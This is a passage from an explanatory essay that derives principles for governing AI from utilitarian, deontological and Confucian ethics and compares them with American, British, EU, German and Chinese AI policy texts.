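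A rule utilitarian considers what would happen if officials could impose heavy losses on any small group whenever the net effect on well-being was positive. Everyone would have reason to fear being in the next group, and people would stop trusting the office with their data. A rule against such losses might therefore produce more well-being than case-by-case calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists two objections, "rule worship" and collapse. The first is that keeping the rule looks irrational for someone who cares about outcomes if breaking it would plainly do more good this time. The second is that if the rule gains an exception for every such case, it permits exactly what act utilitarianism permits.

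Other consequentialists, called prioritarians, give priority to the worse off. They would reject the policy if the ten losers were already badly off. Counting all losses double, by contrast, would also protect ten millionaires. Prioritarianism is probably the most useful of these replies for a drafter, who can write the extra weight into an assessment and defend it in public. But it gives up equal consideration, one of the four claims that define utilitarianism, so a drafter who adopts it should say so in the grounding clause.

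### Principles that follow and principles that become conditional

A principle of benefit follows directly from the utilitarian formula: nobody should deploy a system unless its expected total utility is higher than that of the alternatives, including a simpler system or none. Because the formula includes the probability and size of harms, the drafter also needs a principle of measured risk. It would require testing error rates before launch, checking calibration, and assigning a value to the effect of a wrong decision on the person concerned.

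Proportionality follows from the threshold, because officials have to be surer before they act when a mistake would do more damage. The same reasoning determines how much they should spend on safeguards, and the risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act partly resemble it. An impact assessment records the whole calculation in writing. The office should repeat the assessment, since *C* will change if, for example, investigations start to take six months instead of two weeks.

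Utilitarian support for a privacy principle is weaker and depends on what well-being is. Bentham and Mill were hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. For a hedonist, scanning people does no harm if nobody ever notices and it affects no decision. Preference utilitarians hold that people are better off when they get what they want. If people want not to be watched, scanning them makes them worse off even if they never find out. On either view, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh the loss of privacy.

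For a utilitarian, the case for asking consent also depends on the consequences. An agency has good reason to ask when people know their own interests better than it does, or when they would stop using a service that did not ask. But if refusals would ruin a medical dataset that could prevent many deaths, a utilitarian may use people's data without asking.

The case for explaining decisions depends on whether the benefits exceed the resources used. Suppose each explanation to a flagged claimant uses resources worth 4 units, and a wrong flag does 300 units of harm. If explanations allow one flagged claimant in 50 to get a wrong flag lifted before it does harm, they prevent an average of 6 units of harm per claimant, and the office should provide them. If they help only one in 100, they prevent 3 units, and the office should stop providing them unless other benefits, such as public trust, make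 up the difference.

A utilitarian may still publish any of these principles as a firm rule. Officials who want a new system are likely to overestimate its benefits, and a firm rule guards against that because it does not depend on their estimates. Mill said that even the rule against lying has exceptions, and that people should recognise them and, if possible, define their limits. A drafter can likewise name the exceptions to a consent rule instead of writing "where appropriate".

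Some consequentialists go further and count the violation of a right as bad in itself, or treat it as worse than any other kind of loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a theory would still allow some violations in order to prevent others, so the right is not a constraint. For example, the theory would allow police to search some phones unlawfully if that prevented a larger number of unlawful searches.

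### Is American and British AI policy utilitarian?

Official texts give mixed evidence on whether British and American AI policy is utilitarian. Both countries have links to utilitarianism, Britain through Bentham and Mill and the United States through its regulators' long use of cost-benefit analysis.

The strongest support comes from general instructions to American regulators. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 tells federal agencies to choose the regulatory approach that maximises net benefits, including effects on distribution and equity, unless a statute requires something else. In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, repeated the instruction for agencies that regulate private uses of AI. "Maximise net benefits" is close to the utilitarian formula, but the exception for statutes departs from it by letting a legal right override a larger total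 benefit. Cost-benefit analysts also tend to value effects by what people would pay for them, which gives the rich more influence than equal consideration allows.

The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. *Navigating the AI Ethics Frontier*, by Ali, McOwen and colleagues, summarises its five principles as safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The last would let people opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate". Apart from that qualification, the principles are mostly claims that an individual could make against whoever runs the system. But the Blueprint was not binding, so nobody could enforce them.

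Agencies had to follow OMB's memoranda on their own use of AI. Under President Biden, they had to follow minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, according to AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that the new memorandum merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance.

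Some of the new requirements are consequentialist, as the new label suggests. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, and Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* notes that the tests should identify expected benefits as well as risks. Impact assessments must record potential impacts and costs, according to FairNow, a compliance software company.

The policy still protects rights, although the old label is gone. ML Strategies (2025) reports that OMB defines high-impact AI partly by its effects on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, and that impact assessments must focus on all three. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by an AI-enabled decision. Because agencies can waive the minimum practices if they publish a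 justification, these protections are weaker than constraints, though people keep whatever rights they have under statute. The trade publication MeriTalk found that the memorandum closely follows the Biden guidance, so the change of label is weak evidence of a change in ethical theory.

Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy is a ten-year plan to keep the country a global leader in AI. Ali and colleagues describe its three pillars as investment in the long-term needs of AI, benefits for all sectors and regions, and effective governance. In a 2023 white paper, the government gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability and redress. It has not followed them with a general AI statute. Regulators can weigh risks against benefits in each sector, as a utilitarian would want, but the principle of redress gives individuals a claim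 of their own.

Both governments also pursue aims that utilitarianism does not by itself endorse. M-25-21 lists its goals as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". A utilitarian values only the first for its own sake, and the other two for their effects on people's lives. Economic growth often improves lives, but a smaller gain that reaches poor households can add more well-being than a larger one that reaches shareholders. OMB also tells agencies to "accelerate and scale AI adoption", but a utilitarian has reason to want more AI only where it is better than the alternatives. Du classes the American approach up to 2024 as market-driven and the European one as rights-based, and "market-driven" describes these aims better than "utilitarian" does.

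National advantage is harder still to fit into the theory. *Types of Utilitarianism* says that well-being counts equally regardless of nationality, so if American firms take customers from Canadian ones, the Canadians' losses must be counted along with the Americans' gains. Bentham's wording leaves more room for national advantage, because it refers to the happiness of "the party whose interest is in question", which a minister could take to mean the nation. Mill's standard of an impartial spectator rules out that choice.

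A government can still give a utilitarian reason for attending mainly to its own residents, since it knows their needs and has the means to meet them. That reason supports spending on public services at home, but not holding another country back, unless the government can show that falling behind would lead to something worse for everyone, such as a war. A drafter who wants a utilitarian grounding clause should name the well-being of everyone the system affects, including people abroad, and mention competitiveness only if the clause explains how it serves them.

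## Deriving principles from deontology

A deontologist thinks a benefits office owes claimants an explanation of its decisions, even when explaining does more harm than good and a utilitarian would therefore stop. The deontologist derives the other principles by working out what else the office owes claimants and why.

### Kant's two tests

Immanuel Kant held in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that all moral duties come from one supreme principle, the categorical imperative. He gave several versions of it, and drafters of AI principles have mostly used two.

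The formula of universal law tests a person's maxim, which is the rule they are acting on, including its purpose. The person imagines a world in which everyone follows the maxim, then asks whether the action would still achieve its purpose. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and he could not get a loan by making one.

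A company whose chatbot poses as a human to win customers' trust fails the test for the same reason, because the pretence works only while most human-sounding voices belong to humans. A drafter can derive from this a requirement that chatbot operators tell people the chatbot is a machine.

Some maxims pass this test but fail a second one, because the person could not rationally want to live in the imagined world. Every company could refuse to help people locked out by its product, but a company's owners will sometimes need help themselves, so they cannot consistently want such a world. Kant thought maxims that fail only this second test violate a looser duty, which leaves people some choice about when and how much to help. A drafter would write "must not deceive" for the strict duty and "should support" for the looser one.

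Whether a maxim can become universal depends on how one describes it. "Pose as a human on the third of March" could become universal without damaging anyone's trust. The usual reply is that a maxim must include the real reason for acting, and the date is not the company's reason. An outside reviewer may not know that reason, although the company's design documents often record it.

Kant's formula of humanity tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, and so does nothing wrong. On a common reading, it is wrong to use people in a way they have no chance to agree to because someone has deceived or forced them. Requirements to seek consent and avoid manipulation follow directly from this reading. So does a requirement to hear claimants before stopping their payments,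 since a benefits office that skips the hearing treats them only as a source of savings. A Kantian would also ask patients before using their medical records, even if refusals would ruin a valuable dataset.

### Constraints, penalties and thresholds

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as "side constraints". They limit how people may pursue their goals and are not themselves goals to maximise. Let *A* be the set of available options, *V*(*a*) the value of option *a*, and *F* the options in *A* that break no constraint. The deontologist removes the forbidden options first and chooses the best of the rest:

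$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in F}V(a)$$

A utilitarian maximises over the whole of *A*. (Many deontologists would also let a private person choose a permitted option that is less than the best, but a public agency has less excuse for doing so.)

Suppose the benefits office has three ways to deal with overpayments. Secretly reading claimants' private messages is worth 900 units, interviewing people whose claims look wrong is worth 600, and doing nothing is worth 0. A utilitarian chooses to read the messages. A deontologist who recognises a right to private correspondence rules out that option and chooses the interviews. When judging the policy that helped 90 people at the expense of 10, the deontologist asks whether the ten had a right to what they lost and, if they did, rejects the policy without adding up the gains and losses.

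Even a heavy penalty differs from a constraint, because a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. If the office subtracts 400 units for reading private messages, that option falls to 500 and the office chooses the interviews. But if the messages become worth 1,100 units, the option is worth 700 after the penalty and the office reads them.

Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, let a constraint yield to a large enough catastrophe. They permit a forbidden option *b* only if it beats the best permitted option by at least a threshold *T*:

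$$V(b)-V(a^{*})\ge T$$

If *T* is 5,000, the office may read private messages only when doing so is worth at least 5,600 units.

For a single breach, this inequality gives almost exactly the same answers as a penalty of 5,000, so critics conclude that threshold deontology is utilitarianism with a large weight added. Its defenders can reply by restricting what counts towards the threshold. They might count lives in immediate danger but not a small saving for each of ten million taxpayers, however large the total. A drafter should put that restriction in the text, for example as "except to prevent an imminent threat to life". Critics also object that any particular *T* is arbitrary, but legislators have to make a similarly arbitrary choice when they set a speed limit.

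Constraints are also difficult to apply under uncertainty. Suppose each automated decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wronging the claimant, independently of the others, and the office considers that risk acceptable. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that it has wronged at least one person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The programme as a whole will probably break the constraint even though each decision looks permissible. A drafter therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to each decision or to the system, and what the office must do for the people it wrongs.

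### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross rejected the idea of a single supreme principle and listed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, acting justly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. A person must fulfil a prima facie duty unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

Several of these duties translate easily into AI principles. An office that collected data to pay benefits has in effect promised not to use it for something else. An office that wrongly stopped a payment must make amends by compensating the person as well as correcting the record. Gratitude and self-improvement are less useful to someone drafting principles.

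Ross did not think the greatest total benefit settles conflicts between duties. Suppose keeping a promise to one person produces 1,000 units of good, and breaking it produces 1,001 for someone else. Ross held that one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. He thought the duty not to harm was usually stricter than the duty to help, but he gave no general ranking of duties, so people have to judge each case. This makes his theory realistic but hard to audit, since two conscientious officials can weigh the same duties differently.

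### From the EU Charter to the AI Act

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with a sentence that Albayrakoglu and Aydin trace partly to Kant's idea of persons as ends in themselves: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." Public bodies must therefore refrain from violating dignity and stop others from violating it. The Charter binds the Union's institutions, and member states when they apply Union law. Private software companies have no general duty under it, so legislators need a further law to bind them.

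The next step was a set of voluntary ethics guidelines. The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, and the group's guidelines followed nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). *Ethics guidelines for “trustworthy AI”*, by Gasparotti and Hoffmann, explains that the experts derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights and turned those principles into seven requirements. Access Now, a digital rights group, saw an advantage in starting from rights, because people disagree about ethics and human rights give them some common ground.

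The table sets the four principles and seven requirements beside the closest duties in the AI Act. The legislators did not publish a derivation of those duties from the principles and requirements.

| Principle of 2019 | Requirement of 2019 | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them |
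| Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety | Make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure |
| Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance | Control the quality and origin of training data |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for bias in the data and correct it |
| Fairness | Accountability | Keep records and run a quality management system |
| Explicability | Transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI |
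| Fairness and prevention of harm | Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |

Fung and Etienne place the seven requirements in "the pure Kantian tradition", which overstates the case. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence expected its principles to conflict and asked developers to reason about trade-offs. It wrote that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, which is close to a utilitarian test. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, of December 2018, also referred to maximising benefits and minimising risks. But the group excluded some rights, such as dignity, from any balancing. Its method therefore resembles the filter, with outcomes weighed among the options that remain.

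The last step, to binding law, is less direct. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites the seven requirements but describes them as non-binding. It bases the Act largely on the Union's power to harmonise the internal market, and it describes the "ultimate aim" of AI as increasing human well-being. It appeals to dignity most clearly when explaining the bans, which cover practices that contradict "respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law". The Act therefore appears deontological in this part of the preamble but not in the opening.

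### What applies in December 2026

The Act has staggered starting dates, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them. The position on 5 December 2026 is as follows.

| Part of the Act | Starting date |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
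| Duties to disclose AI and mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (before the amendment, 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (before the amendment, 2 August 2027) |

The original bans were law for 18 months before the rules for enforcing them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The law firm COBALT confirms that the amendment kept the August 2026 date for transparency duties. Providers whose systems were already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content.

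The eight original bans cover manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crime from profiling alone, scraping faces to build databases, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police. Several have exceptions. Most member states consulted in 2025 saw no need to add to the list, but in July 2026 the legislators added the two new bans, citing the spread of "nudification" apps.

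The amendment also weakened some duties. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make these older systems comply.

The Act classes AI as high-risk if authorities use it to decide who receives benefits. If the benefits office installed its flagging program this year, it could wait until August 2030 to meet the duties on human oversight and data quality. Data protection and equality laws still apply in the meantime.

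### Rights or risks

The legislators justify the bans and the high-risk duties differently. The European Commission describes the banned practices as violating rights and values "by their inherent nature", as a deontologist would. It classifies systems as high-risk by the severity and probability of the possible harm, the two quantities used to calculate expected harm. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses itself, subject to objections from Parliament and the Council, but changing the bans requires new legislation.

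The bans are not purely deontological either. Manipulation is banned only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and social scoring only where the resulting treatment is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore separates absolute prohibitions from relative ones. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise says that deciding whether a practice is banned requires case-by-case assessment.

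The two new bans depend partly on purpose, as many deontological rules do. Someone who uses a lawful image tool to make a sexual picture of a real person without consent breaks the ban, but someone whose tool produces one by accident does not, even if the person depicted suffers just as much. A supplier whose product has another purpose breaks the ban only if the tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A utilitarian could defend these distinctions only by their effects, such as keeping useful tools on sale.

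Several scholars think the risk-based part of the Act weakens the rights it was meant to protect. Albayrakoglu and Aydin summarise three of them. Kaminski argues that a regulator who focuses on risk accepts that the technology will be deployed and manages its harms in aggregate, instead of giving redress to the individuals whose rights it infringes. Laux and colleagues argue that the Act confuses whether AI deserves trust with whether its risks are acceptable. Kusche examines how far harm to a fundamental right can be described in terms of risk.

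The earlier example, in which flagging the middle group of claims produced 850 wrong flags, illustrates Kaminski's objection. If better software cut that number to 425, a risk manager would report that the harm had halved. But each of those 425 people would still have lost their payments without good cause, and the improvement would not get them an apology or the money for their rent.

Defenders of the Act can reply that rights law has always involved weighing. Under Article 52 of the Charter, legislators may limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. A court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the burden on the person is excessive. Mahler, also cited in Albayrakoglu and Aydin's review, places the Act between risk management and this legal test. The legislators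 used the same reasoning for the two new bans, arguing that the bans limit free expression and the freedom to do business only proportionately.

The reply answers anyone who thinks that rights don't involve weighing, but it answers Kaminski less well, because courts and risk assessors weigh different things. A court applying a proportionality test starts with one person's right and makes the state justify limiting it, whereas a risk assessor starts with a population and asks how much harm remains. The Act does let people complain to a regulator and, for most stand-alone high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. But they must seek compensation under other laws, which the Act leaves intact.

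The 2026 amendment is better evidence of the Act's ethical basis than the wording is, because it shows which protections the legislators delayed when protecting rights became expensive. They postponed the high-risk duties by up to 16 months, partly because they thought keeping the original date would raise costs unjustifiably, but they postponed none of the existing bans. They therefore treated the high-risk duties as considerations to weigh and the bans as closer to constraints. This fits the description of the Act as a hybrid better than it fits the similarity study's finding that the text most resembles deontology.

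### Germany's rules for automated driving

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of all "utilitarian considerations", yet it also allows licensing only if there is a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human drivers cause.

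Rule 9 concerns accidents that the car cannot avoid. It strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing uninvolved people.

The permission is compatible with the ban on offsetting because they apply at different times. Suppose better emergency braking lowers everyone's chance of dying on a journey from three in a million to two in a million. Nobody knows in advance who will benefit, and each person has reason to accept the change. If a car swerves onto the pavement and kills one pedestrian to save five people in the road, it imposes all the harm on someone who had been safe. The commission forbade this, but it did not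 fully agree on cases where all the possible victims are already in danger and the car can only affect how many die.

The rules can be linked to German constitutional law. Article 1 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable, and the Charter's first article closely follows it. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it would have treated the passengers as mere objects of an operation to save others. The ban on offsetting victims applies the same idea to cars. The case for explaining AI rules by national tradition is therefore stronger for Germany than for most countries, although the evidence points to the influence of a constitution and a court judgment rather than a general German preference for Kant's ethics.

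German legislators adopted only part of Rule 9. Their 2021 law on autonomous driving requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal features, but it does not repeat Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims against one another. The statute therefore bars a manufacturer from designing a car to prefer the young to the old, but the manufacturer has to look to constitutional and criminal law to find out whether the car may prefer five people to one.

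### Objections and replies

Duties can conflict so that every option breaks at least one. In the notation above, *F* is then empty and the formula gives no answer. For example, a developer checking a hiring tool for racial bias may need to know applicants' race, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Without this data, discrimination may continue undetected.

Ross offers the best reply, which is to follow the weightier duty but still honor the other as far as possible. The 2026 amendment has this structure. It treats the duty not to discriminate as weightier than the duty of privacy, so developers may use sensitive data to correct bias, but the duty of privacy still limits how they do so. They may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must secure it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they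 have corrected the bias.

Appeals to dignity are often vague. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. People can also cite dignity on both sides of a question. A family may think a washing robot in a care home insults a resident's dignity, while the resident may prefer the robot to being naked in front of a stranger.

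The objection is fair against a principle that only mentions dignity, but a drafter can answer it by naming the act that violates dignity. The legislators who wrote the new ban on intimate images cited dignity as a reason, but the rule itself covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts without explicit consent. An inspector can apply this rule without a theory of dignity, and the preamble specifies that changing the background of an existing picture does not count.

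The hardest objection to deontology concerns cases where breaking a rule once would prevent others from breaking it more often. Suppose a regulator could stop a company from secretly manipulating 500 people by secretly manipulating one of its employees. If manipulation is so bad, it seems odd to forbid the act that would minimize it. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

Deontologists reply that a constraint governs what one person may do to another, and that the company's victims do not cancel the employee's claim against the regulator. The philosopher Frances Kamm adds that if people were permitted to violate one person's rights to prevent more violations, nobody would have the status of being inviolable. An opponent can answer that the 500 people have a status too, and that the regulator leaves them unprotected.

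The reply is weaker for governments than for individuals, because a state must protect dignity as well as respect it, and so must concern itself with violations by others. European legislators allowed for this in the ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Where national law permits, police may still generate such material to investigate crimes, and testers may try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards. A drafter who wants similar exceptions should name who may use them and for what purpose, since an exception "to prevent greater harm" would let anyone break the rule if they calculated that doing so would prevent more harm than it caused.

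## Deriving principles from Confucian ethics

Confucians start from particular relationships and ask what each side owes the other, whereas Kant's tests apply to people regardless of their relationships. Confucians also believe people become good at meeting these duties only through long practice, so they are wary of any machine that replaces that practice.

### Humaneness, appropriateness, ritual, wisdom and harmony

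The two main sources are the *Analects*, conversations compiled by followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE), and the *Mencius*, which records the teaching of a successor in the fourth century BCE. Neither contains fixed definitions. When students in the *Analects* ask what *ren* (humaneness) is, Confucius gives each a different answer. He tells one that it is to love others, and another, who was traditionally said to talk too much, that a humane person is slow to speak.

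Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or the neighbours' praise. He called this feeling the sprout of *ren* (benevolence). Shame at wrongdoing is the sprout of *yi* (appropriateness), deference is the sprout of *li* (ritual propriety), and the sense of right and wrong is the sprout of *zhi* (wisdom). Mencius thought that everyone has these four sprouts, but that they wither unless people tend them through study, reflection and practice, which Confucians call self-cultivation.

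*Li* ranges from state sacrifices to greeting a guest, and following it takes judgement. Confucius accepted silk ceremonial caps instead of linen ones because they were cheaper, but he refused to follow the new fashion of bowing at the top of the steps, which he thought arrogant. A questioner asked Mencius whether a man should break the rule against touching a woman's hand to save his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius replied that only a wolf would let her drown, and he called the exception *quan*, the weighing of circumstances.

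Official writers use *he* (harmony) more than any other term but explain it the least. According to the *Analects*, an exemplary person harmonises with others without becoming the same as them, while a petty person does the reverse. The classic explanation is in the *Zuo Commentary*, an early chronicle, in which a duke of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him, and the minister Yan Ying replies that the man merely agrees. Yan Ying compares harmony to soup, which a cook makes from different ingredients, such as vinegar, salt and fish, because nobody would eat water seasoned with water. He says that a good minister likewise points out the flaws in a plan the ruler likes. Chenyang Li, in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), accordingly treats harmony as a continuing process in which different parties adjust to one another, often through tension.

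Rulers have duties of their own. Confucius compared a ruler's character to the wind and the people's to the grass, which bends whichever way the wind blows. He warned that people governed by regulations and punishments will learn to evade them without shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. Subjects have a duty to remonstrate, which means telling a superior openly that a course of action is wrong. Confucius said that someone serving a ruler should not deceive him but should stand up to him. Mencius held that a king who tramples on humaneness is no longer a king, so killing the tyrant Zhou was not regicide.

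### Virtue ethics or role ethics

Scholars disagree about what kind of theory Confucian ethics is. Bryan Van Norden and Philip Ivanhoe read the early Confucians as virtue ethicists. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont object that virtue ethicists begin with an individual who has traits and then enters relationships. On their reading, a person is the sum of the roles they live, as someone's daughter, teacher or neighbour, and has no self apart from those roles. They call this view role ethics.

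Reading Confucian ethics as virtue ethics or as role ethics will give a drafter many of the same requirements, but the two readings diverge when a role is unjust. Confucian societies long expected wives to obey husbands. A virtue ethicist can say that a humane person would not accept such obedience, whatever the role requires. A role ethicist has to criticise the role from within, for example by showing that it damages the relationship it was supposed to sustain. This is possible but slower, and a drafter who writes "support existing roles" without such a test will protect bad roles along with good ones. The virtue reading is therefore safer for official use.

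### From relationships to requirements

Pak-Hang Wong has done much to develop these ideas into an ethics of technology. In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012), Wong proposed judging a technology by its effects on harmony and on people's growth as persons, whereas most Western assessments focus on rights and harms to individuals. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) addresses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that people who leave moral work to machines will lose the skill to do it. In Wong's Confucian account, people acquire moral skill through everyday rituals with one another, such as greeting, thanking, apologising and mourning, so replacing human contact with machines removes chances to practise.

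A drafter can derive from this a requirement that AI systems support roles. Before installing a system, an organisation must identify the role it will affect, the people to whom someone in that role has duties, and the parts of the work that fulfil those duties. The system may do the rest. A diagnostic program can rank possible illnesses, but the doctor must still examine the patient and explain the result. A parent can use a program to find a bedtime story, but should still be the one who puts the child to bed.

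A second requirement is to leave room for human judgement. Suppose a school's program marks 4 percent of essays wrongly and its teachers 6 percent. If teachers mark 200 of 1,000 essays themselves, the school should expect 12 errors in those 200 instead of 8. A utilitarian accepts the four extra errors only if the benefits of the teachers' skill later outweigh them. A Confucian has a further reason to accept them, because reading pupils' work is part of being a teacher. The pupils can fairly object that they bear the extra errors for the sake of their teachers' self-cultivation. The best answer is to have teachers mark first and then compare their marks with the program's. This preserves the practice and catches most of the errors. Staff also need authority to depart from a program's advice when they can give a reason, as Mencius's rescuer departs from the rule.

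Confucian harmony requires a system to accommodate differences. A Confucian drafter would therefore ask the benefits office to adapt its phone line to callers who speak minority dialects, and to consult them about how to do it. The office could also raise its recognition rate by telling those callers to speak like everyone else, but that would impose sameness rather than harmony.

Remonstrance and rule by example place requirements on the people in charge. Engineers and clerks must be able to object to a system in writing, superiors must answer in writing, and nobody may punish the objector. The head of the office should sign for the flagging program, publish its errors, and run its checks on senior officials' expense claims before running them on claimants.

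JeeLoo Liu went further in *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2017) and proposed rules for the robot itself. Under these rules, a robot should first fulfil its assigned role, then avoid imposing on people what they would most dislike when it has another option, and then help people improve morally. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Qin Zhu and colleagues (2020) argued on Confucian grounds that a robot should sometimes rebuke a user who gives it an unethical order, since a good companion helps others correct themselves. Liu's ordering is open to a Confucian objection, because a robot that puts its role first resembles the agreeable courtier more than Yan Ying, unless its role includes objecting. Wong's argument also points to a risk that users who rely on a machine's rebukes will stop asking friends and colleagues for honest criticism.

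These requirements suit hospitals, schools and families better than they suit systems that connect strangers. A recommendation algorithm with a billion users has no obvious role towards any of them. Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well shows that Confucians recognise duties to strangers, but the texts describe those duties in far less detail than the duties of a son.

### China's official texts and what they oblige anyone to do

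China's official and semi-official AI texts have become more demanding since 2019, though only some of them bind anyone.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | A research academy | None |
| June 2019 | Eight governance principles | Expert committee | None of their own |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | The same committee | No penalties or enforcement procedure |
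| April 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Ten government bodies | Review of research and development that carries ethical risk |
| May 2026 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines 1.0 | Cybersecurity standards committee | None |
| July 2026 | International ethics action plan | Industry ministry and others | None |

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing AI Principles* as an "initiative" on 28 May 2019. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed them, although the science ministry backs the academy and very likely approved the text. Under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", the principles call for governance across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". This is fairly close to the classical sense of harmony, since it assumes parties who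 differ and have to work together. However, the parties are institutions, and the passage does not mention critics of a government.

Three weeks later the national expert committee published its eight principles, beginning with "harmony and friendliness". Under that heading, in DigiChina's translation, the committee asks developers to enhance human well-being, promote "human-machine harmony", safeguard the security of society and respect human rights. Almost every sentence uses the word "should". The committee also repeats developers' and users' existing obligation to obey the law, telling them to do so strictly.

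The norms of 2021 are more detailed, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, renders the sixth basic requirement as "improvements to the cultivation of ethics". The Chinese word, *suyang*, is the ordinary term for literacy or competence, and the committee explains it as learning about AI ethics and joining in discussion of it, so the requirement is less close to Confucian self-cultivation than the English suggests. The requirement on control gives people a right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to stop the system, which is more surprising in a text that commentators often call collectivist. That right is hard to enforce through the norms because, as the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* observes, the committee did not specify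 how they would be enforced.

China introduced binding duties through its research ethics rules. General measures from 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require any organisation whose AI research touches ethically sensitive fields to have an ethics committee. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the industry ministry and nine other bodies adopted an AI-specific version on 20 March 2026 and published it in early April.

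Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives the new measures in full. The person in charge of a risky project must submit a plan, a description of the algorithm and data, and an assessment of the ethical risks. At least five committee members, including experts in technology, ethics and law, must meet to consider the application, and the committee has 30 days to approve it, require changes or refuse it. In most cases, the committee must review approved projects again at least once a year. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Geopolitechs' commentary says that every AI developer must set up a committee, but the relevant article of the measures refers to the 2023 rule, which covers only sensitive research.

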